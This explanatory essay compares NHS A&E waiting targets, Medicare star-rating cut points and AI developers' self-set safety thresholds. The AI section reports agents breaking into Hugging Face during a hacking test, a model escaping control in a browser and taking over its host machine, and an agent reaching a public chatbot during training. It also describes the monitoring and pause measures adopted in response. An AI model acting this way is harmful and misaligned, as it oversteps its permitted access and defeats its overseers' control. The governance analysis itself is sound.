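In 2019, the NHS began testing a different kind of measure, the average time patients spend in A&E, as part of a clinical review of its standards. NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions* records that 14 trusts tried this and other new measures between May 2019 and May 2023 and stopped reporting their four-hour results.

Targeting the average length of stay would remove the four-hour cutoff. Suppose a department has 100 patients. If it discharges one of them after 235 minutes instead of 245, its four-hour score rises by a full point, but its average falls by only a tenth of a minute. If it cuts another patient's stay from 14 hours to seven, its four-hour score doesn't change, but its average falls by 4.2 minutes. So an average gives hospitals a reason to keep helping patients who have already waited more than four hours. But a hospital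 can also lower its average by treating minor cases even faster while a few patients wait all day.

The trial was an attempt to revise the proxy to fit its goal better, but the new measure did not replace the old one. NHS England's statistical account of the trial covers the gap it left in the national figures but not how patients fared. The pandemic began less than a year into the trial and changed demand and working practices, so any before-and-after comparison would have been hard to interpret.

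The old rule had practical advantages that probably helped it survive. It is part of the NHS Constitution, which lists patients' rights and the pledges made to them. It is easy to understand, and its results go back two decades. Dropping it while performance was poor would have looked like an attempt to hide the decline.

NHS England has instead added measures alongside the four-hour target. Since April 2023 it has published the number of patients who spend more than 12 hours in A&E, counted from arrival. In November 2025 it announced separate four-hour results for the larger and specialist departments. These measures show long waits and departmental differences that the overall percentage does not, but publishing a figure creates less pressure than setting a target for it.

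### A credible goal or an excuse

The two reductions differ. Some patients need more than four hours of tests or observation, so a 98% target left little room for sound medical judgement. A 95% target left more room and still put pressure on hospitals. All the evidence that the target saved lives comes from after the 2010 cut. Managers, doctors and regulators told Gruber and colleagues that the four-hour limit mattered more to hospitals than the exact percentage, because hospitals tried to get as many patients as possible through in time. If so, the cut to 95% may have changed daily work very little.

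The case for 78% is based on what hospitals could achieve rather than what patients need. This can be sensible. In the toy calculation of effort and gaming, an optimiser gives up when a threshold takes too much effort to reach, and a hospital at 73% may see little point in working towards 95%. But the results under the lower target were modest. The share in January 2026 was half a point lower than a year earlier, and in February, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026), it was 0.7 points higher than a year earlier. The jump to 77.1% in March, when the target fell due, could have been the result of a brief push to meet the deadline, but April's similar result makes that less likely.

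Lowering the required share also did nothing for the patients who waited longest. National Health Executive's *England's Emergency Departments Faced Second-Worst October for 12-Hour Waits* (2025) reports that one patient in nine at major departments waited 12 hours or more in October 2025. Each of them counted the same under the target as someone who left five minutes after the four-hour limit. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, which represents emergency doctors, wanted the NHS to deal with these waits first.

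On balance, the 78% target was defensible as a step towards recovery, but it would become an excuse for missing the standard if it were made permanent. Keeping 95% as the official standard partly guards against this, because the shortfall stays visible.

The bodies whose performance the target reflects have kept the power to revise it. The government set the original target, and NHS England, which oversees the hospitals, set the 78% target and publishes the results. Outside bodies have mostly checked the figures. The National Audit Office criticised how hospitals recorded waiting times in 2004, and in 2017 the statistics regulator complained that the data came out too slowly. Bevan and Hood wanted checks that hospitals could not prepare for, including random inspections and an independent office to audit performance data. Such an office could catch false records and ambulance queues, but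 the government and NHS England would still set the target.

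## Medicare star ratings: cut-offs recalculated every year

England's four-hour target changes only when the government or NHS England decides to change it. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) uses a formula to reset most of its Medicare quality cut-offs every year, based on how well insurers have just done. Medicare is public health insurance for older and disabled people. Those who choose Medicare Advantage get their cover from a private insurer, which the government pays. CMS rates each insurer's contracts, which can include several plans, from one to five stars.

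CMS began publishing the ratings in 2008 to help people choose a plan. Since 2012 they have also affected how much CMS pays insurers. The stars are a proxy for the true objective, which is good care and service.

### What four stars are worth

*Elevance Health, Inc. v. Becerra* (2024), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, explains the bonus rules. CMS sets a benchmark, the most it will pay to cover an average person in an area, and insurers submit bids. An insurer that bids below the benchmark receives its bid plus a share of the difference, called a rebate, which it can spend on extra benefits or lower premiums. A higher rating can raise both the benchmark and the insurer's share. A four-star rating raises the benchmark by 5%, according to the actuarial firm Wakely's *Summary of 2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2025).

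The table shows what this means for an insurer that bids $900 a month where the ordinary benchmark is $1,000. The dollar amounts are invented.

| Rating | Benchmark | Insurer's share of the difference | Monthly rebate per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stars | $1,000 | 50% | $50.00 |
| 3.5 stars | $1,000 | 65% | $65.00 |
| 4 stars | $1,050 | 65% | $97.50 |
| 4.5 or 5 stars | $1,050 | 70% | $105.00 |

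The step from 3.5 to 4 stars adds $32.50 per member per month, more than four times as much as the step from 4 to 4.5. For an insurer with 400,000 members, that is $156 million a year. Many insurers are close to the 4-star line. Becker's *CMS recalculates MA star ratings payments in wake of Clover lawsuit* reports that 175 contracts with drug coverage had 3.5 stars for 2026.

### From raw scores to stars

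For the 2024 ratings, CMS used 42 measures, 30 for health plans and 12 for drug plans. The measures include how many patients return to hospital within 30 days, how often members complain, and how many take their diabetes medication as prescribed. For patient surveys, CMS uses contracts' relative positions and tests of statistical significance. For every other measure, it finds four *cut points* that divide the contracts' scores into five groups.

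CMS first removes extreme scores, a step called Tukey outlier deletion. It calculates the distance between the first and third quartiles, which span the middle half of the scores, and removes any score more than three times that distance below the first quartile or above the third. If the quartiles are 80 and 88, the distance is 8 and CMS removes scores below 56.

CMS then uses a clustering algorithm to look for natural gaps. The algorithm starts with each contract in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. CMS takes the cut points from the stage when five groups remain. It runs the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different random tenth of the contracts each time, and averages the results.

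Finally, a *guardrail* limits how far each cut point can move from the previous year. For measures scored from 0 to 100, the limit is five points in either direction. For other measures, it is 5% of the range of the previous year's scores, excluding outliers. Measures in their first three years have no guardrail.

Each contract now has a whole number of stars on each measure. CMS takes a weighted average and rounds it to the nearest half star. A "reward factor" also raises the ratings of contracts that do well consistently.

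### Losing a star with an unchanged score

Suppose ten contracts have the scores below on one measure. Between the two years, contract X stays at 87 and every other contract improves by three points. The example leaves out the repeated sampling, and no score is extreme enough to discard.

| Stars | Scores in year one | Scores in year two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93, 94 | 96, 97 |
| 4 | **87 (X)**, 88 | 91 |
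| 3 | 82, 83 | 85, 86, **87 (X)** |
| 2 | 76, 77 | 79, 80 |
| 1 | 70, 71 | 73, 74 |

If each cut point is the lowest score in its group, the four-star cut point rises from 87 to 91. That increase is within the guardrail, so X drops to three stars. If the measure carries a twentieth of the total weight and X's overall average was 3.78, the average falls to 3.73. That rounds to 3.5 instead of 4, so X loses its bonus even though its members received the same care as before.

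If every contract got worse, the cut points would probably fall, as Wakely's *2025 Star Rating Cut Point Changes* (2024) points out. Insurers could then keep their stars while care deteriorated.

Until the mid-2010s, CMS also set fixed four-star thresholds for some measures. An insurer knows exactly what a fixed threshold requires, but has less reason to improve after passing it. Grading on a curve keeps insurers under pressure as long as their rivals are improving. It also largely avoids the ratchet effect, because one contract among about 500 hardly moves the cut points.

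The ratings still contain a small ratchet. One measure rewards improvement over the contract's own previous year, so an unusually good year makes it harder to improve in the next. The current regulation, eCFR's *Adding, updating, and removing measures*, limits this effect for the best performers. If a contract has five stars on a measure in both years, CMS treats even a significant decline in its score as no change.

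### How outlier removal raised the cut points

CMS adopted the guardrail in 2019 and first used it for the 2023 ratings. It adopted outlier removal in 2020 and first used it for the 2024 ratings. Both changes were meant to make cut points more stable, but outlier removal also made high ratings harder to get. Extreme scores are more often very low than very high. A few contracts with very low scores can make up the whole one-star group, so mediocre contracts get at least two stars. Once CMS removes those scores, the algorithm forms its lowest group from better ones, and the lower cut points rise.

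CMS had expected this and estimated that the change would save Medicare $809 million in 2024 and $1.45 billion in 2030. Stability was a reasonable aim, but CMS also had a financial interest in the result.

Healthcare Dive reports that about 42% of contracts with drug coverage received four stars or more for 2024, fewer than in either of the previous two years. Tritt and Winters (2023), in *2024 Star Ratings*, call outlier removal the main cause of that year's decline in ratings. The share was 40% for 2025, according to Oliver Wyman's *Bar Keeps Rising For Medicare Advantage Star Ratings*, and the consultancy found no change for 2026. For 2027 it was nearly 37%, according to a CMS fact sheet cited in Mundo Now's *Medicare Releases 2027 Star Ratings for Plans* (2026).

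The share of *members* in such contracts fell from 89% for 2022 to 63% for 2025, then recovered to about 71% for 2027. A few very large contracts can cause such swings. At Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, the share dropped from 94% for 2024 to 25% for 2025 and 20% for 2026, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Humana's largest contract, with more than two million members, rose from 3.5 to 4 stars for 2027.

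Neither series shows whether care improved, because the cut points also changed from year to year.

### The 2024 lawsuits

Outlier removal and the guardrail conflicted in the first year that CMS used them together. Limiting movement from the actual 2023 cut points would have prevented much of the increase caused by removing outliers. So CMS recalculated the 2023 cut points as if it had already removed outliers that year, and applied the guardrail to these hypothetical figures.

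In a hypothetical example, the actual 2023 cut point for three stars is 70, the recalculated 2023 cut point is 76, and clustering for 2024 gives 79. CMS measures the increase from 76. The three-point rise is within the guardrail's five-point limit, so the cut point becomes 79. If CMS measured from 70 instead, the guardrail would cap the cut point at 75. A contract scoring 77 would get two stars under CMS's method and three under the alternative.

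Wakely's *2024 Star Rating Cut Point Changes* (2024) found that the new cut points differed from the actual 2023 ones by far more than 5%, and changed most at two and three stars. SCAN, a non-profit California insurer, fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5. Using the actual 2023 cut points would have given it 4 stars and made it eligible for about $250 million in additional funding.

SCAN sued, and in *SCAN Health Plan v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2024), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its favour because CMS had not followed its own regulation. The regulation limits how far a cut point can move from "the prior year's" cut point, which he read as the actual one. CMS had described its plan in the explanatory text published with its rules but had never put it into the regulation. SCAN did not dispute that CMS had the legal power to remove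 outliers or use hypothetical cut points for a year.

Four days later, another judge on the same court partly upheld a similar claim by the insurer Elevance. One of its contracts had received 0.37 complaints per 1,000 members, which earned three stars on that measure. The judge did the calculations and confirmed that the actual 2023 cut points would have given it more stars.

CMS then recalculated the 2024 ratings for every insurer, not just the two that had won. Coral Health Advisors' *Health Care Matters* (2024) reports that each contract kept the higher of its two ratings, and that insurers could submit new bids until 28 June. CMS had published the original ratings the previous October.

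The rulings delayed the effect of outlier removal but did not end it. *Pointing the Way* (Winters and Tritt, 2025) lists the gradual introduction of outlier removal, the guardrails and real improvement in quality among the causes of changes to the 2026 cut points. An insurer could therefore face higher cut points for several years because of a rule that CMS adopted in 2020.

### A pass mark that arrives after the work

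Insurers cannot know the cut points during the period that CMS measures. The ratings published in October 2026 determine bonuses for 2028, but for many measures they reflect care in 2025. By the time an insurer learns that it narrowly missed four stars, it can no longer improve that year's care.

Even with the five-point guardrail, a contract can lose two stars on a measure in one year without its score changing. For taking diabetes medication as prescribed, the 2024 cut points were 80%, 85%, 87% and 91%, so a contract at 91% had five stars. If every cut point then rose by the full five points, three stars would start at 90% and four at 92%, and the same 91% would earn only three stars.

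Health plans can also be uncertain about the method. SCAN's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that his company had read the rules closely and was still surprised by how CMS applied them (*Judge sides with SCAN Health Plan in dispute with CMS*).

CMS has acknowledged that guardrails, which limit how far cut-offs can move each year, trade accuracy for predictability. In its 2019 rule, it explained that a limit on how far cut-offs can rise can inflate ratings when insurers improve by more than the limit. A limit on how far they can fall can make ratings too low when performance drops across the industry. A tighter guardrail would help insurers plan, but star ratings would take longer to reflect what the best contracts had shown to be possible.

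CMS could instead publish cut points based on older scores before the year begins. Insurers would then know their target, and everyone who reached it would get the bonus. But CMS would have to pay more bonuses if scores generally improved more than it expected, whereas the present formula limits the number of winners by raising the cut points.

### Which measures count

In May 2026, a federal judge in Georgia went beyond the 2024 rulings and found fault with 20 measures used to rate the insurer Clover, according to *Clover Insurance v. HHS*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Ten used data from outside the three established collections of clinical and survey data that the law allows. CMS had not put the detailed specifications for the other ten through the public consultation required for regulations. Groom Law Group's *Oh My Stars* notes that courts had previously accepted only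 claims that CMS broke its own rules.

Removing the measures raised Clover's rating for 2026 from 3.5 stars to 4.5. According to MedCity News' *CMS Recalculates Star Ratings Again* (2026), Clover claimed that the original rating would have cost it $120 million in bonuses. In a filing in *Clover Insurance Company v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the government argued that Clover had simply challenged the measures that hurt its rating. Clover had boasted about three of those measures, all on taking medication, in a press release a year earlier.

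CMS again recalculated other insurers' ratings, but this time it removed only the measures that relied on the wrong kind of data and kept those it had not consulted on. CMS's *Update to 2027 Quality Bonus Payment Determinations* (2026) specifies that the recalculation could raise a contract's rating but not lower it. SCAN has sued again to have the remaining disputed measures removed as well. SCAN Health Plan's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) claims that removing them would raise its rating from 4 to 4.5 stars, which would be worth $125 million.

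The law remains unsettled. CMS has appealed the Clover ruling, and Humana's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) argues that the ruling contradicts another judge's decision in Humana's case.

The stars have become harder to compare. Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses* reports that the plans covering about 98% of Clover's members received five stars for 2027 with the 20 measures left out. Clover says they would have received 4.5 with the measures included. A person choosing a plan sees Clover's five stars beside ratings that can depend on as many as 43 measures.

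Lawsuits also push ratings upward. Insurers sue when they think a rating is too low, and in both recalculations CMS kept any rating that would have fallen. Some contracts therefore gained stars without any change in care.

### Do more stars mean better care?

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in 2020 that the system "reports inaccurate information on quality". Unlike SCAN, which quotes this conclusion in its complaint, the commission has no obvious interest in discrediting the ratings.

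Clover's case also gives reason for doubt, because its rating for one year changed by a full star depending on which measures counted. A good measure of overall quality should not be so sensitive to that choice, although removing 20 measures is a drastic change. The lawsuits offer little evidence about patients' health, because judges were deciding what the law allowed. Comparing deaths or illness between high- and low-rated plans would be a more direct test, but it would have to account for differences in who joins them.

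CMS checks for false or missing data. It cuts a measure to one star when an auditor finds an insurer's clinical data biased. It also estimates how many members' appeals an insurer should have sent to an independent reviewer but did not, since withholding cases could make the insurer look better. The insurer loses one star when at least 20% are missing, rising to four stars at 80%, with an allowance for statistical uncertainty. These checks catch misreporting, but not an insurer that accurately reports work of little use to patients.

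### Retiring exhausted measures

The regulation gives three standard grounds for removing a measure: new clinical guidelines mean that it no longer matches good health outcomes, its statistical reliability is low, or the outside organisation that maintains it retires it. Reaching a ceiling is not one of these grounds, so CMS can remove a measure for that reason alone only by proposing a new rule and considering public comments.

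Some of these cases may count as low reliability, because when nearly every contract scores about the same, chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. But large contracts can have very precise scores, so a measure may stay statistically reliable after the differences have become too small to matter to patients.

Keeping a measure on which contracts all score about the same does harm because the formula still divides them into five groups. If all contracts score between 95% and 99%, a single point can separate three stars from four. Insurers may then spend money on gaining that point instead of improving care where it is poor.

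CMS publishes results for a new measure for at least two years before counting it in the ratings. A substantial change to an existing measure also requires two years, during which CMS can continue to score the old version. This gives insurers warning and lets CMS find faults before the results affect payments, but a measure that is no longer useful may remain in the ratings while its replacement is being tested.

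In April 2026 CMS finalised the removal of 11 measures and abandoned a planned reward for health equity, according to Holland & Knight's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage And Part D Rule* (2026). In November it proposed removing 19 more, which would leave 15 from the 2030 ratings on. McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026) explains that nearly all of the 19 are process measures, which CMS considers records of completed tasks rather than accurate signs of good care. The 15 that would remain mostly cover patients' health and experience, though one is the completion rate for medication reviews.

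This comes closer to refitting the proxy than the annual movement of cut points does. It would make high ratings harder to get. CMS estimates that, with changes already under way, ratings would fall for 58% of contracts with drug coverage, and about 20% of all Medicare Advantage contracts would lose their bonuses. The proposal also drops the reward factor, partly because performance has risen and varies less across contracts.

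### A bonus without a cliff

CMS proposes to replace the stars with "Diamond Ratings" in 12 states from 2029 to 2038. The new ratings would use tenths of a point, with up to 40 cut points per measure instead of four. The benchmark would rise by 0% to 5% depending on the rating, instead of jumping by 5% at four stars.

In the earlier example, moving from 3.5 to 4 stars was worth $32.50 per member each month. If the same gain were spread evenly over 20 steps, each step would be worth about $1.60. Insurers would have less reason to concentrate on contracts just below a cut-off, or to go to court over a rounding difference. They would also have a reason to keep improving at every level.

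The proposed comparison groups could bring back the ratchet effect. CMS would compare parent companies only with others in the same state, and would separately rate most plans for people who have both Medicare and Medicaid. In a state with four companies, each would account for a quarter of the results being compared, whereas each contract is now one of about 500 nationally. CMS plans to use different methods in states with fewer than three companies, but states with three or four could have much the same problem.

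## Capability thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have set thresholds for themselves that they would rather not reach, unlike Medicare insurers, who want to reach the cut-off for four stars. This is because if a model crosses one of these thresholds, its developer must pay for safeguards, delay a release or even stop training. The companies publish these rules in *frontier safety policies*, which cover their most capable models and the most serious harms, such as those from mass-casualty weapons.

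A typical policy describes a dangerous ability, how the company will test for it, and the safeguards the company will apply once a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features these policies share, including conditions for halting development, an intention not to underestimate models' abilities in testing, and a procedure for updating the policy.

Developers therefore have a reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. They can also reduce their obligations by rewriting the policy, either by redefining the dangerous ability or by requiring weaker safeguards. Weakening the safeguards attracts less attention because the threshold stays the same.

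### How OpenAI decides that a model is dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas and sets two thresholds for each.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without people |
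| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

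OpenAI must keep a model at the High level under strong security during development. If the danger is biological, chemical or cyber, it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until it has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

Some of these thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could miss a large increase in danger that built up in small steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice completes 10% of a dangerous procedure with 2021 tools, 30% with last year's model and 45% with this year's. The new model adds only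 15 percentage points over last year's model, but 35 over the 2021 tools.

OpenAI first runs automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a capability threshold. It can follow these tests with slower work, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools may later reveal more. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs these scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

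### Anthropic narrows a security rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needs ASL-3 safeguards if it could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic had to publish a new version before it took effect, so outsiders could see the changes but were not guaranteed time to object.

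Anthropic changed the policy twice in the spring of 2025. On 31 March, it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split its AI research threshold in two. These changes clarified when a model would need safeguards beyond ASL-3, so they mostly tightened the policy or made it more precise.

On 14 May, Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 standard, which includes protection against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The new version no longer required this protection to work against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could not rule it out.

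There is a reasonable case for the change. Stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access is much harder than stopping an ordinary criminal group, and the standard had already excluded states that target Anthropic specifically. But Anthropic could have made that case a year earlier. Because it changed the rule just before the rule applied, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected an unrealistic requirement or excused itself from one it had failed to meet.

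### The end of the pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

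The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports. Anthropic's duty to stop is therefore looser, but the company is expected to explain more. Anthropic's board had the final say in the previous version's approval procedure.

The argument for a condition about competitors is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little. If a less careful rival is close behind, it will soon build the same model, and the careful company will have lost its influence over how the industry develops. This argument is plausible, and it is strongest when several companies have models of nearly equal capability.

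But that is also when the condition does the most damage, because it removes the duty to pause when competition most tempts companies to rush. If three companies are within a month of each other, none has a significant lead, and all three could use this reasoning to continue with a model that each considers unsafe. The duty still applies to a company that is far ahead, which would lose the least by pausing. Each company also has to judge its own lead, which it cannot measure well without knowing what its rivals have not yet released.

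Anthropic has since slowed down without the old pledge. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.) This is evidence that a company may show restraint without having pledged to. But other companies and governments can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a pledge, because they learn of the pause only when the company chooses it.

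### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Even before version 3.0, Anthropic had made some allowance for competitors. It said in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI added its own clause on competitors when it revised the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, rated each model's risk after safeguards. OpenAI could release only models rated medium or lower, and could continue developing only those rated high or lower. The revision removed the low and medium levels and required the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more room for discretion.

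The same version lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them and stay more protective than the other developer.

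These conditions make the clause stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but its weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Suppose five developers score their safeguards from 1 to 10, and one releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. The other four each calculate that a second poorly protected model would add little danger. If each then lowers its safeguards from 8 to 4, all four are still more careful than the first developer, but criminals now have five weakly protected models available instead of one. A flaw that one company fixes quickly may still be open in another's model.

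The clause formally loosened the duty, but OpenAI relied on its own tests and did not invoke the clause when it explained its safeguards in August and September 2026.

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger. It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, on the grounds that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research because fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to secret information. OpenAI says outside consultations contributed to the revision, but the Safety Advisory Group is the body that can recommend changes to the framework.

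### A Critical model before the rewrite

In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Events moved faster than the document.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

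OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It said it would "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework* to bring together safeguards in training and deployment. It made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered.

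The break-in shows why OpenAI needed these stricter measures. Its old rules focused on models before release and on widespread internal use, but the agents caused harm during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

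#### The finding of 1 September

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then designated a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score on a public test can reflect memorised answers, so OpenAI wrote a new version with 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

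The definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in September 2026 repeats the April 2025 definition almost word for word, so the company did not move the threshold to avoid this result. OpenAI also replaced a saturated test with newer, more realistic ones, which strengthened the case against its own model.

It is harder to decide whether OpenAI met the duty attached to the threshold. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large run it had held back. A strict reader could argue that all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could answer that the duty to halt began only with the formal finding, and that by then it had described the safeguards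 such a model needs.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company had not published a revised framework containing the standard. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the finding, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as work in progress. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use them, and OpenAI now wants documents of this kind before any large reinforcement learning run continues.

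OpenAI supported its decision to release Astra with strong test results. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. About one forbidden request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so the release depended on further safeguards, including automatic filters, stricter rules for risky accounts and limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

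Outsiders had little time to examine any of this. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It had promised to publish the full details of its safety tests on launch day.

Later in September, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. Press reports linked the pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task, so the August controls evidently had some gaps.

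In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff use the models, it tests and monitors them closely, and when it releases them, it adds protections against misuse.

#### A separate document for legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its *Preparedness Framework*, covers the company's obligations under the EU's AI Act and Californian law. In it, OpenAI says it will continue to use and revise the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently from these laws and go beyond what they require.

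The companion document is reviewed on a more regular timetable. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must assess it at least once a year, and must consider at least every six months whether to update its EU safety reports on its most capable models. The head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, all OpenAI executives, can propose changes. European officials can check whether the company complies with the law, but OpenAI alone decides what the *Preparedness Framework* requires.

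### Correcting a rule or escaping it

Google DeepMind follows a similar procedure. Its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024 and revised twice in 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. The company's own governance bodies then decide whether the safeguards are adequate. DeepMind has warned that such measures fully protect society only if other developers adopt them too.

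All three companies set their own thresholds, test their own models and judge the results themselves. The Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, objects that "'Critical' is OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI." It credits the company with disclosing facts against its own interest, but says outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's Critical corresponds to any other developer's threshold. It proposes a public registry of which systems have crossed which thresholds and on what evidence.

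The companies defend changing their thresholds by saying that they set the early ones before the dangerous models existed and must correct them as they learn. The Hugging Face incident supports this. In 2023, nobody at OpenAI could have known that its first serious cyber incident would come from a test, and holding the company to a framework centred on release would have made the next incident more likely.

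Critics answer that a limit does not bind companies if they rewrite it as they approach it. Anthropic's May 2025 change fits that description, as does version 3.0, in that the company dropped its promise to stop as stopping became more expensive. Ignorance is a weaker defence here because neither change depended on a surprising discovery about AI. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that employees could steal weights and that competitors might not pause.

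A company could apply looser rules only to models whose training begins at least six months after the change, and let stricter rules take effect at once. It could then still correct a mistaken threshold, but could not loosen one to excuse a model it was about to release. Under such a policy, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the old security standard, while OpenAI's monitoring requirements of August 2026 could have taken effect immediately. Six months might be too long to wait after a real error, for example if a safeguard turned out to cause harm, and the company could then ask an outside body for an exception.

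### A shared limit that rises with confidence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. The first of its two principles is that there should be limits on how capable *superintelligence* (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as confidence in safety techniques increases and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

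The argument for the first principle is that good behaviour may not be enough, because even a system that shares its makers' intentions could escape their control if they cannot understand what it does. To argue for common rules for all developers, OpenAI points to its own pause in September, when it gave up time without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. If all developers shared the same thresholds, a company would not fall behind for being cautious, and the reason for OpenAI's clause on rivals would largely disappear.

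News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. He wanted developers to agree on common measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

#### Perplexity as the proxy

OpenAI favours *perplexity* as the basis for the thresholds, alongside other evaluations, and calls it the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability p to each one that actually comes next:

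perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were picking at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

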